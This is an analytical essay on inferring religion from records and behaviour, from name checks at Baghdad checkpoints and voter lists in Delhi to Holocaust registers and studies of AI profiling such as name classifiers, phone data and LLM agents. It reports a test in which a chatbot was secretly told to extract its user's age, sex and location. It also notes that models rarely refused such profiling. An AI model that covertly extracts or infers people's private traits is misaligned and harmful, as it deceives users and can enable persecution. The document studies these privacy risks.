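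Iraqi names can suggest a person's sect because of the dispute over who should have succeeded the Prophet Muhammad. Shia Muslims hold that the succession belonged to Ali, so they rarely name a son after Omar, one of the men who came before him. WWRN's *Iraqis faking their IDs to hide religious affiliations*, a Knight Ridder newspaper report, lists Othman and Abu Bakr as other Sunni names, and Abdul Hussein and Abdul Zahara as Shia ones. A tribal surname could also be a clue. In April 2006 police found the bodies of 14 young men on a Baghdad rubbish heap. All of them were called Omar, and the killers had laid their identity cards on their chests.

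On 9 July 2006, gunmen set up checkpoints in the Jihad district, checked people's identity cards and killed at least 40 Sunnis, according to the *Human Rights Report* (2006) by the United Nations mission in Iraq (UNAMI). Sunni groups did the same to Shia. Both sides' checkpoints relied mostly on names, according to Al-Monitor (2013), which reported that the fear of being targeted for one's name had returned.

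As a rule for identifying Sunnis, the name "Omar" had high precision but low recall. Almost every Omar was a Sunni, but most Sunnis had other names, some of them common to both sects. The rule took seconds to apply and needed no preparation or office, though it helped that some of the police were on the killers' side. The New York Sun's *In Iraq, Sunnis Pose as Shiites To Elude Death Squads* reported that a police brigade of 800 men had been stood down for helping death squads. A driver told Knight Ridder that officers at one checkpoint were looking for "Omar" and, when he asked which Omar, answered that any would do.

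Because everybody knew the rule, people could get round it. Some changed their names legally. Taipei Times (2006) reported on a page of newspaper notices in which one Omar became Samir, a family dropped its Sunni tribal name and a Christian father renamed his son Michael as Ali. Dawn reported that another Omar, at the state registry, had chosen Abdullah because it could belong to either sect. Others bought forged cards for $25 to $100. AP's *What's in a name?* reported that in the Jihad attack, gunmen released a Sunni calligrapher who showed a false card with a Shia name, and seized two young men standing beside him.

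A false card made new errors possible, since a Sunni posing as a Shia could be stopped at a Sunni checkpoint. One policeman wanted three cards, so that he could ask whoever stopped him, "Who do you want me to be?" False cards also only worked on strangers. TIME interviewed a man named Omar who told his kidnappers that his name was Haider, but they already knew his real name and his father's, so they must have had another source. The US military was meanwhile collecting fingerprints and other biometric data from Iraqis. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, warned in *Iraqi Biometric Identification System* that nothing appeared to prevent the use of this database for ethnic cleansing. Anyone who could match a person's fingerprint to a name in the database would not have been fooled by a false card.

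### Delhi and Ahmedabad

Two Sikh bodyguards assassinated Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, on 31 October 1984, and attacks on Sikhs in Delhi began that evening. The Justice Nanavati Commission of Inquiry's *Report* gives an official inquiry's count of 2,733 dead in the city, most of whom died on 1 and 2 November. Mobs therefore had to find Sikh homes within about a day. The commission concluded that they attacked "in a systematic manner and without much fear of the police" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, 2014).

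The 1984 Sikh Archive, a campaigning site, collects sworn statements and other accounts of how the mobs found the houses. One witness saw men with a list marking Sikh homes on the night of 31 October. Another saw a politician's assistant pointing out houses from a voter list to a crowd of about 2,000. A student looked over a motorcyclist's shoulder and saw house numbers with the name of each head of household, usually a Singh. According to the archive, attackers also used school registers and ration lists to find homes they had missed.

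The name Singh is a weaker clue than Omar, because many Hindus in northern India share it, though the mobs could correct mistakes at the door, since many Sikh men wear a turban and uncut beard, and neighbours knew who lived where. But Amar Singh testified that Hindu friends hid him and told the men who came looking that strangers had already taken away his body. They replied that his name had not yet been struck off their list.

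One of the sources in Delhi was in fact a religious register, the roll of Sikhs who elect the committee that runs their temples in the city. The archive identifies this roll as the attackers' main source, with the ordinary voter list and other records used as a check. It also reports claims by a former official and the victims' lawyer that the government had compiled details of Delhi's Sikhs months before the attacks. Those claims depend on private conversations, and no official inquiry has traced the lists. The speed of the attacks does not prove that anyone prepared lists for them in advance. Indian parties use voter lists at every election, so a local party worker could already have had one and known how to read it.

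The method reappeared in Gujarat in 2002, after a train fire killed Hindu pilgrims. Human Rights Watch's *Overview of the Attacks Against Muslims* cites dozens of witnesses who described crowds arriving by truck with computer printouts of Muslim families' addresses and properties. Some of the information came from Ahmedabad's city government. If the city's records gave only owners' names, somebody had to pick out the Muslim ones, which a local clerk could do by reading them.

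An Indian magazine counted 1,679 houses and 1,965 shops burnt in Ahmedabad, the great majority of them Muslim-owned. This suggests that the attackers made few mistakes about which properties were Muslim-owned, though many Muslims lived in areas where attackers needed no list to find them. Human Rights Watch's *We Have No Orders To Save You* (2002), titled after what police told Muslims who asked for help, gives an official death toll across Gujarat of more than 850 by April and unofficial estimates of up to 2,000.

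### How new inference is

Estimating religion from ordinary data is therefore an old practice. The gunman who read "Omar" and the men who looked for "Singh" on a voter list were doing attribute inference by hand, and software that classifies names works on the same principle. Leaving religion out of a country's records has never prevented this inference when the records contain names.

Until recently, though, inference depended on people who knew the place. A stranger cannot tell which Singh is a Sikh, and the German police in Copenhagen needed Danish guides. Local people could also mislead the searchers, as Amar Singh's friends did. Self-declaration depended on the victims' cooperation, and about a third of Belgium's Jews did not declare themselves. A program that infers religion doesn't need anyone to come forward, and an outsider can run it on the records of a whole country at once. It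 could also combine a name with a phone's movements and a person's friends, and a $25 card would then give much less protection than it did in Baghdad.

A lack of information had not always held the killers back, however. Delhi's voter lists had existed for years before anybody used them to find Sikhs to kill. What changed on 31 October 1984 was that party workers were willing to lead mobs and the police let them. AI would add little where a neighbour with a voter list can already find the victims. It would add most where persecutors do not know the people they are looking for, or where a minority is scattered through a large city and has names like everybody else's.

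## Statistical comparisons: how much registers contributed

Writers usually estimate how many people would have escaped without a register by comparing countries. Seltzer and Anderson estimate that 73 per cent of Jews died in the Netherlands, 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, and they say the Dutch registration system played an important role in the arrests.

The Germans classed about 140,000 people in the Netherlands as Jews. At the Dutch death rate of 73 per cent, about 102,200 of them died. At the Belgian rate, about 56,000 would have died, or 46,200 fewer. At the French rate, the difference would be 67,200. The Dutch card file may not account for all of either difference.

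The exact percentages matter little. Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands* uses 74, 38 and 25 per cent, partly because it counts Jews who killed themselves or died in hiding, and these figures widen the Dutch-Belgian gap to 50,400. The problem is the assumption that the Netherlands would have had Belgium's death rate if the only difference had been worse records.

Belgium had a register too, so the comparison is between a very good register and a fairly good one. Tammes describes how Belgian municipalities put up posters telling Jews to come forward, made out a card for each one over 15 and passed changes of address to the German security police. Antwerp took on forty temporary staff for the work. The historian Lieven Saerens cites an estimate that the security police eventually had cards on 55,670 Jews in Belgium, including children, or about 84 per cent of the Jewish population.

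### What else differed between the countries

The Netherlands was crowded, had few forests and bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reviews the argument that this left Jews there with fewer places to hide or flee. Griffioen and Zeller doubt it, because between 200,000 and 300,000 Dutch men managed to hide from forced labour from mid-1943. Croes replies that forests might still have saved Jews who found no refuge. That is a fair point, but nobody can say how many Jews this would have been.

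Germany also governed the three countries differently. Hitler put a civilian administration in charge of the Netherlands, with committed Nazis and the SS in strong positions, while the generals who ran Belgium and occupied France cared more about the war with Britain. When deportations began in all three countries in July 1942, the German police controlled them almost alone in the Netherlands. Griffioen and Zeller consider this the main reason for the high Dutch death rate, because it let the police deceive Jews. The police issued tens of thousands of provisional exemptions and cancelled them one by one. They left Jewish hospitals and old people's homes alone for months, then emptied them. In Belgium the police relied on violent raids, which drove the remaining Jews into hiding.

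Croes thinks the exemptions explain less than this. In April 1943, 93 per cent of the exempted Jewish Council employees and their families lived in Amsterdam, yet survival was just as low in Rotterdam as in Amsterdam.

Local police are a popular explanation, but they do not fit all three countries. The table gives Griffioen and Zeller's figures.

| Country | Jews | Killed | Share killed | Share of deported Jews whom the country's ordinary police arrested |
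|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 104,000 | 74% | one in four |
| Belgium | 66,000 | over 25,000 | 38% | one in six |
| France | 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% | two in three |

French police made the largest share of arrests, yet France had the lowest death rate. The Germans' dependence on the French government helps explain this. When that government stopped large-scale arrests from October 1942, after protests by bishops and pressure from the United States, deportations stalled for long periods.

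Rescue came late in the Netherlands, where Griffioen and Zeller date the hiding networks to the strikes of April and May 1943. By then the Germans had deported most of the Jews they would deport. Belgians and French people had a reason to organise sooner, because in October 1942 the Germans began forcing many of them to work in Germany.

Croes disputes part of this account too. He estimates that at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands hid, many of them from the first weeks of the deportations, and that from September 1942 about half of those called up did not report. In his view, the Netherlands stands out because the hunters caught so many people in hiding, at least 12,000 compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where a similar number hid. Griffioen and Zeller object that the 12,000 includes people arrested for offences such as breaking the curfew, and they estimate that about a third of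 the Jews in hiding were caught.

In Amsterdam, a gang of 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties caught about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding. The register was probably of limited use in finding people in hiding, since it held the addresses they had left. It must have helped more in the earlier phase, when the police sent call-ups by name and took people from their homes.

The effects of the rival explanations are therefore hard to separate. Summoning people in batches and granting or cancelling exemptions required an accurate file, and the speed of the deportations mattered because the hiding networks were not ready. Some of what Griffioen and Zeller attribute to deception and timing may therefore be an effect of the register. Other differences could have hidden part of the register's effect, so 46,200 is not a safe upper limit.

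### Many countries at once

Tammes extended the comparison from three countries to 21 countries and areas that the Nazis occupied or that collaborated with them. He tested whether registration was essential, in which case few Jews should have died where nobody registered them, and whether it was merely useful, in which case more should have died where registration was thorough. He found no significant effect of registration on the share of Jews killed, either in this comparison or in a second one across all Dutch municipalities.

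His cases help to explain why. In the part of France that Italy had occupied, SS men without lists seized men on the street and deported those who were circumcised, a crude form of attribute inference. In Athens, the withdrawing Italians destroyed their lists of Jews, and the rabbi, Elia Barzilai, and the community's leaders refused to supply another. This delayed the Germans, but they then ordered Jews to register at the synagogue and began deporting them in March 1944.

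The finding counts against the strong claim that registration was indispensable, but it is weaker evidence that registration made no difference. With 21 cases, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.43 to pass the usual test of significance, so a factor that accounted for a sixth of the variation between countries would fail that test more than half the time. The cases also differ in many other ways. As Tammes notes, some Eastern European countries had less registration than the Netherlands and even higher death rates, but the war there was also far more violent from the start. The Dutch municipalities had all followed the same registration order in nearly the same way, so Tammes had little variation to test.

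### Towns under the same register

Comparing towns within one country at least holds the occupier and the law constant. For an earlier study, Croes and Tammes matched the lists of Jews that Dutch municipalities had made for the Germans in 1941 and 1942 with a memorial book of the dead, using names and birth dates. Their data covered 126,619 people in 306 of the 496 municipalities with Jewish residents. They counted anyone they did not find in the book as a survivor, so a misspelled name could put a victim among the survivors. Their survival rate of 29.6 per cent is about 2.5 points above the accepted national figure.

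Survival rates varied widely between towns. In the Netherlands, 12.9 per cent of Jews survived in Assen, 25.3 per cent in Amsterdam, 52.1 per cent in Enschede and 67 per cent in Zeist. In Belgium, 63 per cent survived in Brussels but only 35 per cent in Antwerp. Jews in Enschede were more likely to survive than Jews in Antwerp, even though the Dutch register was better.

Croes and Tammes then looked for patterns in the 47 municipalities with at least 100 Jews, using a statistical model that separates the effects of individuals, towns and police districts. Fewer Jews survived where more of the local police were pro-German or where Christians of different denominations seldom married one another. More survived where there were more Catholics or more Jewish converts to Christianity, whose friends and relatives could help other Jews. Neither a pro-German mayor nor the local vote for the Dutch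 Nazi party made a significant difference.

The result for Catholics puzzled Croes. The political scientist Robert Braun offered an explanation in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide* (2016), which mapped 93 per cent of Dutch Jews and the churches near them. Jews escaped more often if they lived near a church of the local religious minority, whether Catholic in a Protestant region or Protestant in a Catholic one. The pattern held within single municipalities, so differences in tolerance between towns do not fully explain it.

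Comparing Dutch towns cannot show how much registration lowered survival, because registration was nearly complete everywhere. If the register had cut the survival rate by 15 points in every town, the gaps between towns would be the same as they are now. The variation between towns does show that registration did not make death certain, since about half the registered Jews of some towns survived. But it does not support Croes's conclusion that registration cannot explain the country's low survival rate.

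The evidence from Antwerp points the other way. Tammes reports Saerens's view that more Jews died there than in Brussels partly because the city had registered foreign Jews earlier and kept more exact records when it handed out the yellow stars. Other historians add that the Antwerp police were more willing to help with arrests. Because Antwerp had both the records and the willing police, and there are so few cities to compare, nobody can separate the two effects.

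### Did refugees survive by staying off the register?

Seltzer and Anderson appear to offer direct evidence that the register led to deaths. They say that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. The best explanation, in their view, is that the refugees avoided registration, while most Dutch Jews did not.

*Surviving the Holocaust* (Tammes, 2017) makes it possible to test this. Tammes linked 76,916 people on a list of Amsterdam's Jews, made in about May 1941 from the compulsory registration, to three databases of victims. Between 74.3 and 75.3 per cent of them died at the hands of the Nazis. He then used logistic regression to estimate how much each characteristic changed the odds of survival (the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying) while holding the others constant.

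Jews born abroad had 1.59 times the odds of survival of those born in the Netherlands. In the model's reference case, a young Dutch-born woman or girl without a job had a 24.4 per cent chance of survival. If she had been born abroad, her chance would have been 33.8 per cent. Everyone on the list had registered, so avoiding registration cannot explain this advantage.

The rest of the evidence doesn't support the claim either. About 21,800 of the Jews registered in the country were foreign citizens, and historians know of hardly anyone who refused to register. Croes also finds that German Jews, the largest group of refugees, survived no more often than Dutch Jews nationwide. They did survive more often in Amsterdam, where German Jews held posts in the Jewish Council and could obtain exemptions for relatives. People who had already fled the Nazis may also have been quicker to hide. In Antwerp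 and Paris, by contrast, immigrants were over-represented among those deported.

The Amsterdam figures still have a weakness, because Tammes, too, counted people as survivors if he could not find them among the dead. Foreign names may have been easier to misspell, so some foreign Jews who died may have been counted as survivors. Tammes found only 3,094 of the 18,772 presumed survivors on post-war lists. However, German and Polish Jews were over-represented among those he found, so misspelling is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

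Jews who had left the religion did better still, with almost three times the odds of survival of members of the main Jewish congregation, and converts to Christianity had about six times the odds. Jews married to non-Jews had more than five times the odds of other Jews, largely because the Germans exempted them from deportation, though about 37 per cent of them died. The Germans defined Jews by descent, so all these people were on the register, but they did not all face the same risk. Tammes suggests that contacts outside the Jewish community helped those who had left it.

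### Lens, where many did not register

The most direct test comes from Lens, a mining town in northern France, because more than half of its Jews did not declare themselves. Nicolas Mariot and Claire Zalc traced what happened to them in a 2010 book. Jablonka (2012), in *The 993rd Man*, welcomed the book as a step towards a social history of genocide. Mercklé and Zalc (2018), in *Peut-on modéliser la persécution*, applied statistical models to the same data. Of the 992 people in the data, 460 had declared themselves Jewish in late 1940. Police arrested 491, and 449 died after deportation.

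Citizenship affected both registration and arrest, so the raw figures do not show that registration protected people. Among French citizens, 60 per cent declared themselves and 35 per cent were later arrested. Among Polish citizens, 51 per cent declared themselves and 59 per cent were later arrested. French citizens were more willing to register, and the French authorities were more reluctant to arrest them.

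Mercklé and Zalc found that declaring oneself had no significant effect on arrest (odds ratio 0.90, where 1 means no difference) after controlling for citizenship, age, sex, occupation, family status, whether a person had left town and whether the authorities had identified them by any route. Leaving Lens greatly reduced the odds of arrest, with a ratio of 0.02, though police elsewhere in France still arrested 218 of the 610 who left. The round-ups of 11 and 25 September 1942 took all but about ten of the Jews still in the town, so those who had stayed gained almost nothing from not having declared themselves. The authorities also had other ways to identify Jews, including asking the neighbours.

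This is good evidence that in a small town, where neighbours talked to the police, refusing to register did not by itself save people. It does not measure the whole effect of registration. The authorities were almost certain to identify anyone who declared, and the model holds identification constant, so it leaves out the main way a declaration could have led to arrest. Registration may also have prompted some people to leave, and Mercklé and Zalc ask whether departure was a cause or a consequence of persecution. And one person's declaration could expose a brother or a wife who had not declared.

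### What would settle more

The comparisons show that persecutors could kill a large share of a community without a good register, and that many people listed in an excellent one survived. Registers probably made arrests faster and more complete where police were willing and people were still at home, but no study gives a defensible estimate of the effect. The effect of a list made by AI would also be hard to estimate, because it would depend on who acted on the list and how much warning people had.

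Better evidence would have to come from people whose registration differed for reasons unrelated to the danger they were in. The French form may offer such a case because, according to Tammes, it asked only married people for an address. In provinces where the police had no other record, single people were therefore on the list without a location. Historians could estimate how much addresses contributed to arrests by comparing the arrests of married and single people there with those in Belgium, where the cards gave everyone's address. They would still have to allow for single people finding it easier to move or hide.

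Another approach would be to record whether each arrest began with a visit to the registered address, an informer's tip or a check on the street. For Amsterdam, Tammes proposes adding dates from the Jewish Council's index cards, which show when people received exemptions, reached the transit camp and left on a train. That would show who the police took from home and who they caught later. The post-war Dutch government destroyed the original registration forms. In April 1946 it also told the municipalities to send in the marked cards for destruction.

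## Controlled tests: how well religion can be inferred from behaviour

Historians cannot observe how an occupation would have gone without its religious register, but researchers can directly test a method of inferring religion. They collect data about people whose religion they know, let a program guess it, and count the mistakes. How reliable the count is depends on how they learned the right answers. Some researchers asked people, some relied on their own reading of a person's posts, and some invented the people. Several well-known experiments did not test religion, and their results may not apply to it, because a program that can guess a writer's city from slang may do much better or worse at guessing whether the writer is Catholic.

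### Facebook Likes

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published an early large test using data from about 58,000 American volunteers on Facebook, where users click "Like" on bands, films, brands and causes. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, an article on psychological testing, the researchers made a table of users and some 55,000 Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had clicked. They compressed it to 100 numbers per user with singular value decomposition, which merges columns that tend to go together, and predicted each trait from those numbers.

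Religion was one of the traits. Kosinski and colleagues reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82 for distinguishing Muslim users from Christian users. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen Muslim as more likely to be Muslim than a randomly chosen Christian. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The AUC of 0.82 is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen Muslim as more likely to be Muslim than a randomly chosen Christian, not the share of users it sorts correctly. It stays the same whether Muslims make up half of the users or one in a hundred, so it does not show how many people on a list of suspected Muslims would be Muslims. The comparison also left out Jews, Hindus and people with no religion, whom a program would have to classify in any real population. It covered only people willing to state their religion, and someone who hides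 it out of fear may also avoid the Likes that would reveal it.

Models of this kind can make predictions from a different type of data than they were trained on. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices*, a survey of the field, describes a study in which researchers trained models on Likes and then used them to predict age, gender, religion and political views from search queries. The difficult part was collecting data on thousands of people whose traits the researchers already knew, to train the models.

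### South Asian names

The most thorough test of inferring religion uses people's names, as the gunmen in Baghdad and the mobs in Delhi did. In *It's All in the Name*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020) trained programs on a survey of more than 115,000 rural households in 17 Indian states, in which people had told interviewers their religion. They held back 17,207 names for the final test.

The study's best program, a support vector machine, learns which short runs of letters distinguish one group's names from another's. It works partly because Muslim names in South Asia come mostly from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, while most others have Sanskrit or Dravidian roots. An older method looked names up in a dictionary and could classify fewer than 60 per cent of them. The new program can classify names that were not in its training data.

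The table gives the model's results when it had both a person's name and the name of a parent or spouse. The counts of people are calculated from the precision and recall that Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi report.

| Religion | People in the test | Correctly identified | Others wrongly given this label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindu | 14,540 | 14,370 | 297 | 98% | 99% |
| Muslim | 1,570 | 1,507 | 54 | 97% | 96% |
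| Sikh | 551 | 472 | 92 | 84% | 86% |
| Christian | 421 | 291 | 36 | 89% | 69% |
| Buddhist | 73 | 52 | 4 | 93% | 71% |
| Jain | 52 | 25 | 7 | 78% | 48% |

The program was very accurate for Muslims, missing 63 of 1,570 and wrongly labelling 54 other people as Muslim. It did much worse for Christians and Jains, and it classified most of the people it missed in the smaller groups as Hindu. Christian converts in India often keep their Hindu names, and no program could identify those converts from their names alone.

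For Delhi, the results that matter are those for Sikhs. When the program had only one name to work from, 65 per cent of the people it labelled Sikh were Sikhs. Adding a relative's name raised that to 84 per cent. The remaining errors probably include Hindus called Singh.

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi worried that some people had hidden their religion from the interviewers. They therefore ran a second test on 20,000 heads of household from a public government list in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. The list did not give religion, so the two researchers read the names and labelled each person as Muslim or not. They agreed on 99.91 per cent of the labels. Measured against these labels, the program had a precision of 98 per cent and a recall of 89 per cent for Muslims.

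This second test instead measures whether the program reads names as an educated Indian would. If a Muslim has a name that sounds Hindu, the researchers and the program may both get it wrong, and the test would count their agreement as a success. For a persecutor who goes by names, agreement with human readers may be the more relevant figure, because it measures imputed religion, the religion others assign to a person. The names on this real list were also shorter, averaging 9 characters compared with 16 in the survey, and with a single name the program found only 81 per cent of the people whom the researchers had labelled Muslim.

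The researchers conclude that the benefits, such as exposing discrimination in welfare schemes, should outweigh the danger. They argue that landlords, employers and local rioters can already read names, and that the government has the census. The cases of Delhi and Ahmedabad support this argument for a man with the voter list of his own district. It is weaker for outsiders and for anyone classifying a whole state. The program classified all 17,207 names in less than half a second, and Sugat Chaturvedi and other colleagues have used one of the models to assign a religion to more than 25 million households in rural Uttar Pradesh.

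Language models now infer religion without a survey to learn from. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) uses "ethnicity" broadly, to include caste and religious sect. It reports that small models trained on records labelled by a large model beat Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, the usual method in the United States, which combines a surname with the make-up of the neighbourhood. That method estimates race, so this does not show how well a model can tell one sect from another. The more important finding here is that the small models run free of charge on the user's own computer, where no company can refuse a request.

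### Phones at prayer time and in places of worship

Names mostly reveal the community a person was born into, but phone records can show what people do. In *Measuring Religion from Behavior*, Dube, Blumenstock and Callen (2022) sought to measure how observant people in Afghanistan were, rather than which religion they followed, since nearly everybody there is Muslim. Islam requires prayer five times a day, and talking invalidates a prayer, so they looked at whether calls fell off at prayer time.

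The study used anonymised records of 22 billion calls that nearly 10 million people made between 2013 and 2020. About 15 minutes after the start of the sunset prayer, calls nationwide were roughly 25 per cent lower. The dip moved with the time of sunset, which varies by season and region, and this rules out the end of the working day as the cause.

To check whether the dip was related to religion, Dube and colleagues surveyed a small number of phone users and, with their consent, linked the answers to their call records. The survey asked how important people considered practices such as praying five times a day. People who scored one standard deviation higher on the resulting index of religiosity had a 44 per cent larger dip. This is a correlation between call records and people's own statements. The researchers did not try to classify individuals as observant or non-observant, so they report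 no precision or recall. A lack of calls during the dip is also very weak evidence about one person, since most people are not on the phone in any given quarter of an hour.

The dip does not measure belief either. It was largest in districts controlled or contested by the Taliban, who enforced religious rules, sometimes with violence. A man who prays at sunset leaves the same record as one who puts his phone away because a patrol might pass. Dube and colleagues argue that social pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because people also sent fewer texts, used less mobile data and made fewer calls to customer-service lines, which neighbours would hardly notice. They accept that they cannot separate private piety from outward conformity.

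A later version of the study, *Measuring religion from behavior* (Dube, Blumenstock and Callen, 2026), uses about 23 billion calls to measure religious observance in Afghanistan. It finds that observance fell after attacks by Islamist insurgents and rose during droughts in farming areas. Few Afghans can have changed their religion because of a drought, so observance presumably changed while affiliation stayed the same.

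The published results are closer to small-area counts than to identified records, because the main analysis divides the country into 10-kilometre squares. Other economists have used similarly broad measures of religious practice, such as Google searches for "prayer" or brighter lights at night during Ramadan. The phone company, however, holds records for each subscriber.

The economist Devin Pope used 2019 location data from more than two million smartphones to study visits to places of worship in the United States. He found that 73 per cent of people entered one at least once that year on its main day of worship, but only about 5 per cent went weekly. In surveys, about 22 per cent of Americans say they go every week. Pope could identify a building's denomination, but he could not check what each phone's owner believed.

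The gap between 5 and 22 per cent probably arises partly because people exaggerate their churchgoing and partly because phones stay at home and location data are incomplete. Counting one visit as a sign of faith would flag nearly three-quarters of Americans, including wedding guests, electricians and tourists, while requiring weekly visits would miss most people who say they worship weekly and every believer who prays only at home. The weekly rule would also wrongly count the woman in Munich who goes to Mass for the singing but doesn't believe in God.

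### What language models infer from posts

The experiment that drew attention to language models did not test religion. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues collected 5,814 comments from 520 users of Reddit, a discussion site where people mostly write under pseudonyms. They asked nine models to guess eight traits: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. In one example, a person complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, answered that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

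GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2 per cent. It did best on sex, at 97.8 per cent, and worst on income, at 62.5 per cent. Because accuracy varied so much between traits, there is good reason not to apply any of these figures to religion. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Llama 2, which anyone could download, scored 51 per cent in its smallest version and 66 per cent in its largest.

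Staab and his co-authors produced the correct answers by reading the Reddit profiles and recording what they could infer, without asking the users. They spent about 112 hours on this, could search the web and, unlike the models, saw which forum each comment came from. They kept only the labels they were at least "quite certain" of, which left 1,066, or about two of a possible eight per person.

GPT-4 matched a careful human reader 85.5 per cent of the time in cases where the reader had found a clue, so the figure doesn't apply to a random Reddit user and a random trait. For three-quarters of the possible answers, the readers found too little to be confident. Selecting cases this way would matter even more for religion, since many people never write anything that bears on it.

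The experiment gives solid evidence about cost and speed. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models needed a hundredth of the money and a 240th of the time that humans did. Unlike the programs trained on Likes or names, these models had no special training for the task.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with a hidden instruction to find out its user's age, sex and place of residence. A second copy of GPT-4 played the user and was told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed 59.2 per cent of them correctly. The test again did not include religion. A language model playing a cautious person may also reveal more or less than a real person would.

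The researchers then tested two defences, the first of which was anonymisation. They ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that replaces places, names, organisations, dates, ages and numbers with asterisks, and gave GPT-4 the result. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86 per cent to about 55 per cent. The tool helped most where a person had stated a fact outright, cutting accuracy on those labels from 85 to 44 per cent. On the labels that human readers had found hardest, accuracy fell only from 69 to 62 per cent. The tool can remove the word "Melbourne", but it leaves indirect clues such as a mention of a hook turn, a driving manoeuvre associated with the city.

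An anonymisation tool could similarly delete the name of a mosque but leave in a mention of a meal after sunset. The experiment didn't measure how often that would happen. Other researchers have since built stronger anonymisation tools that use language models.

The second defence was alignment, the training that companies give a model so that it declines harmful requests. The models rarely declined. Meta's refused none of the requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8 per cent and Google's 10.7 per cent. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so a different safety filter may have caused them. The tests used models from 2023 and covered traits such as age and income. A model might treat a direct question about someone's religion differently, and newer refusal tests cover more sensitive traits.

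### AutoProfiler

Staab and colleagues gave a model one person's comments and a fixed list of traits. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, removed both limits. Their system, AutoProfiler, uses four language-model programs. The first plans, the second downloads a user's posts, the third extracts personal details, and the fourth removes duplicates and contradictions. The cycle repeats until no posts remain, and the system records any kind of personal detail it finds.

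Du and colleagues chose 250 of the most active Reddit users they could find, with an average of 857 comments each. AutoProfiler, running on GPT-4, produced about 86 personal details per user. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 details and judged all the high-confidence ones to be correct. The system had given high confidence to 98 per cent of the details. The researchers acknowledge that they had no answers from the users themselves to check their judgements against.

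The details fall into ten categories, which include health, finance, relationships and "secrets" such as sexual orientation, but none is for religion. AutoProfiler has no fixed list of traits, so it may well have recorded some people's faith, but the accuracy figures do not show how often it would have been right about religion.

For a firmer check, Du and colleagues used tweets from 220 people whose identities they knew: the 100 most-followed individuals on Twitter, 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students. They first masked names and places in the tweets. Of the details inferred, 86 to 90 per cent were correct with GPT-4 and 89 to 91 per cent with the newer GPT-5. They checked the details about researchers and students against personal web pages. For the celebrities, they had another copy of GPT-4 judge the answers from its training, which is a weak check because the text such models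 learn from covers celebrities' lives extensively. The profiles also helped to match some pseudonymous accounts to named people.

The third test used 300 invented people whose comments a language model had written, so the researchers knew every right answer. They could also compare AutoProfiler with the simpler method of Staab and colleagues. With GPT-4, AutoProfiler raised accuracy on occupation from 74 to 95 per cent and on location from 80 to 88 per cent. The results column headed "REL" stands for relationship status, not religion. Religion was not among the eight traits tested, which were the same as on Reddit in 2023.

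Comments written for invented people are tidier than real ones, so Du and colleagues replaced a tenth of each person's comments with somebody else's. Accuracy fell only slightly, but the replacements were random. People who are afraid change the most revealing details on purpose, as men named Omar in Baghdad did with their names. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a 2018 review, notes that inference is much harder when people pose as someone else. None of the experiments in this section tested people who were trying to mislead.

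Using GPT-4, AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and 59 cents to profile each Twitter user, and the researchers estimated that the same work would take a person an hour. Models have since improved considerably, and prices have fallen. Stronger models will probably find more of the clues in a person's posts, but they cannot infer a faith that the posts do not reflect.

### Advertisements

People can decide not to post, but they have less control over the advertisements they see. Facebook chooses these partly by predicting what each user will respond to, so they may reveal something about that user. In 2022 Meta, Facebook's owner, stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive categories, including religious practices. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advertisements would still reveal private information about the people who saw them.

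The researchers used 435,314 advertisements that 891 Australian Facebook users had seen between 2021 and 2023. The users had volunteered to install a browser extension that recorded the advertisements. A Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, described each advertisement and then guessed the user's gender, age, income, education, employment and preferred party. The researchers checked these guesses against a questionnaire the users had filled in. They did not test religion, although Meta's ban would have made it an obvious trait to include.

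Party preference is perhaps the closest thing to a belief on the list. The model was right for 41.6 per cent of users, about twice the 19.9 per cent that Chen and colleagues give for guesses drawn at random from national election figures. That comparison makes the result look more alarming than it is, because their volunteers were not typical Australians. Labor supporters made up 37 per cent of them, and supporters of the Liberal-National coalition 3 per cent. Someone who answered "Labor" every time would have been right for 37 per cent, less than five points behind the model.

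The model inferred gender and age more accurately. It got gender right for 76 per cent of users, in a group that was 64 per cent men, and its age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. It got income right about 9 per cent of the time, hardly better than picking one of the twelve brackets at random. Six people who looked at the advertisements from 100 browsing sessions guessed the party correctly in 25 per cent of cases. On the same sessions, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right in 32 per cent of cases, and newer and stronger models in 25 to 31 per cent. Since both people and stronger models did poorly, the most likely explanation is that a handful of advertisements contains little information about politics. Advertisements for religious schools, halal food or pilgrimages might reveal more about religion, or members of a religious minority might see few of them, but this experiment cannot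 show which is true.

### From writing style to stated belief

Some of these guesses don't require a language model. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) applied much simpler statistical classifiers to more than a million Reddit comments whose writers had stated their gender, age, country or personality type. They did not test religion. They compared each classifier with a rule that always guesses the most common answer, and scored both by macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each group and averages the results across groups.

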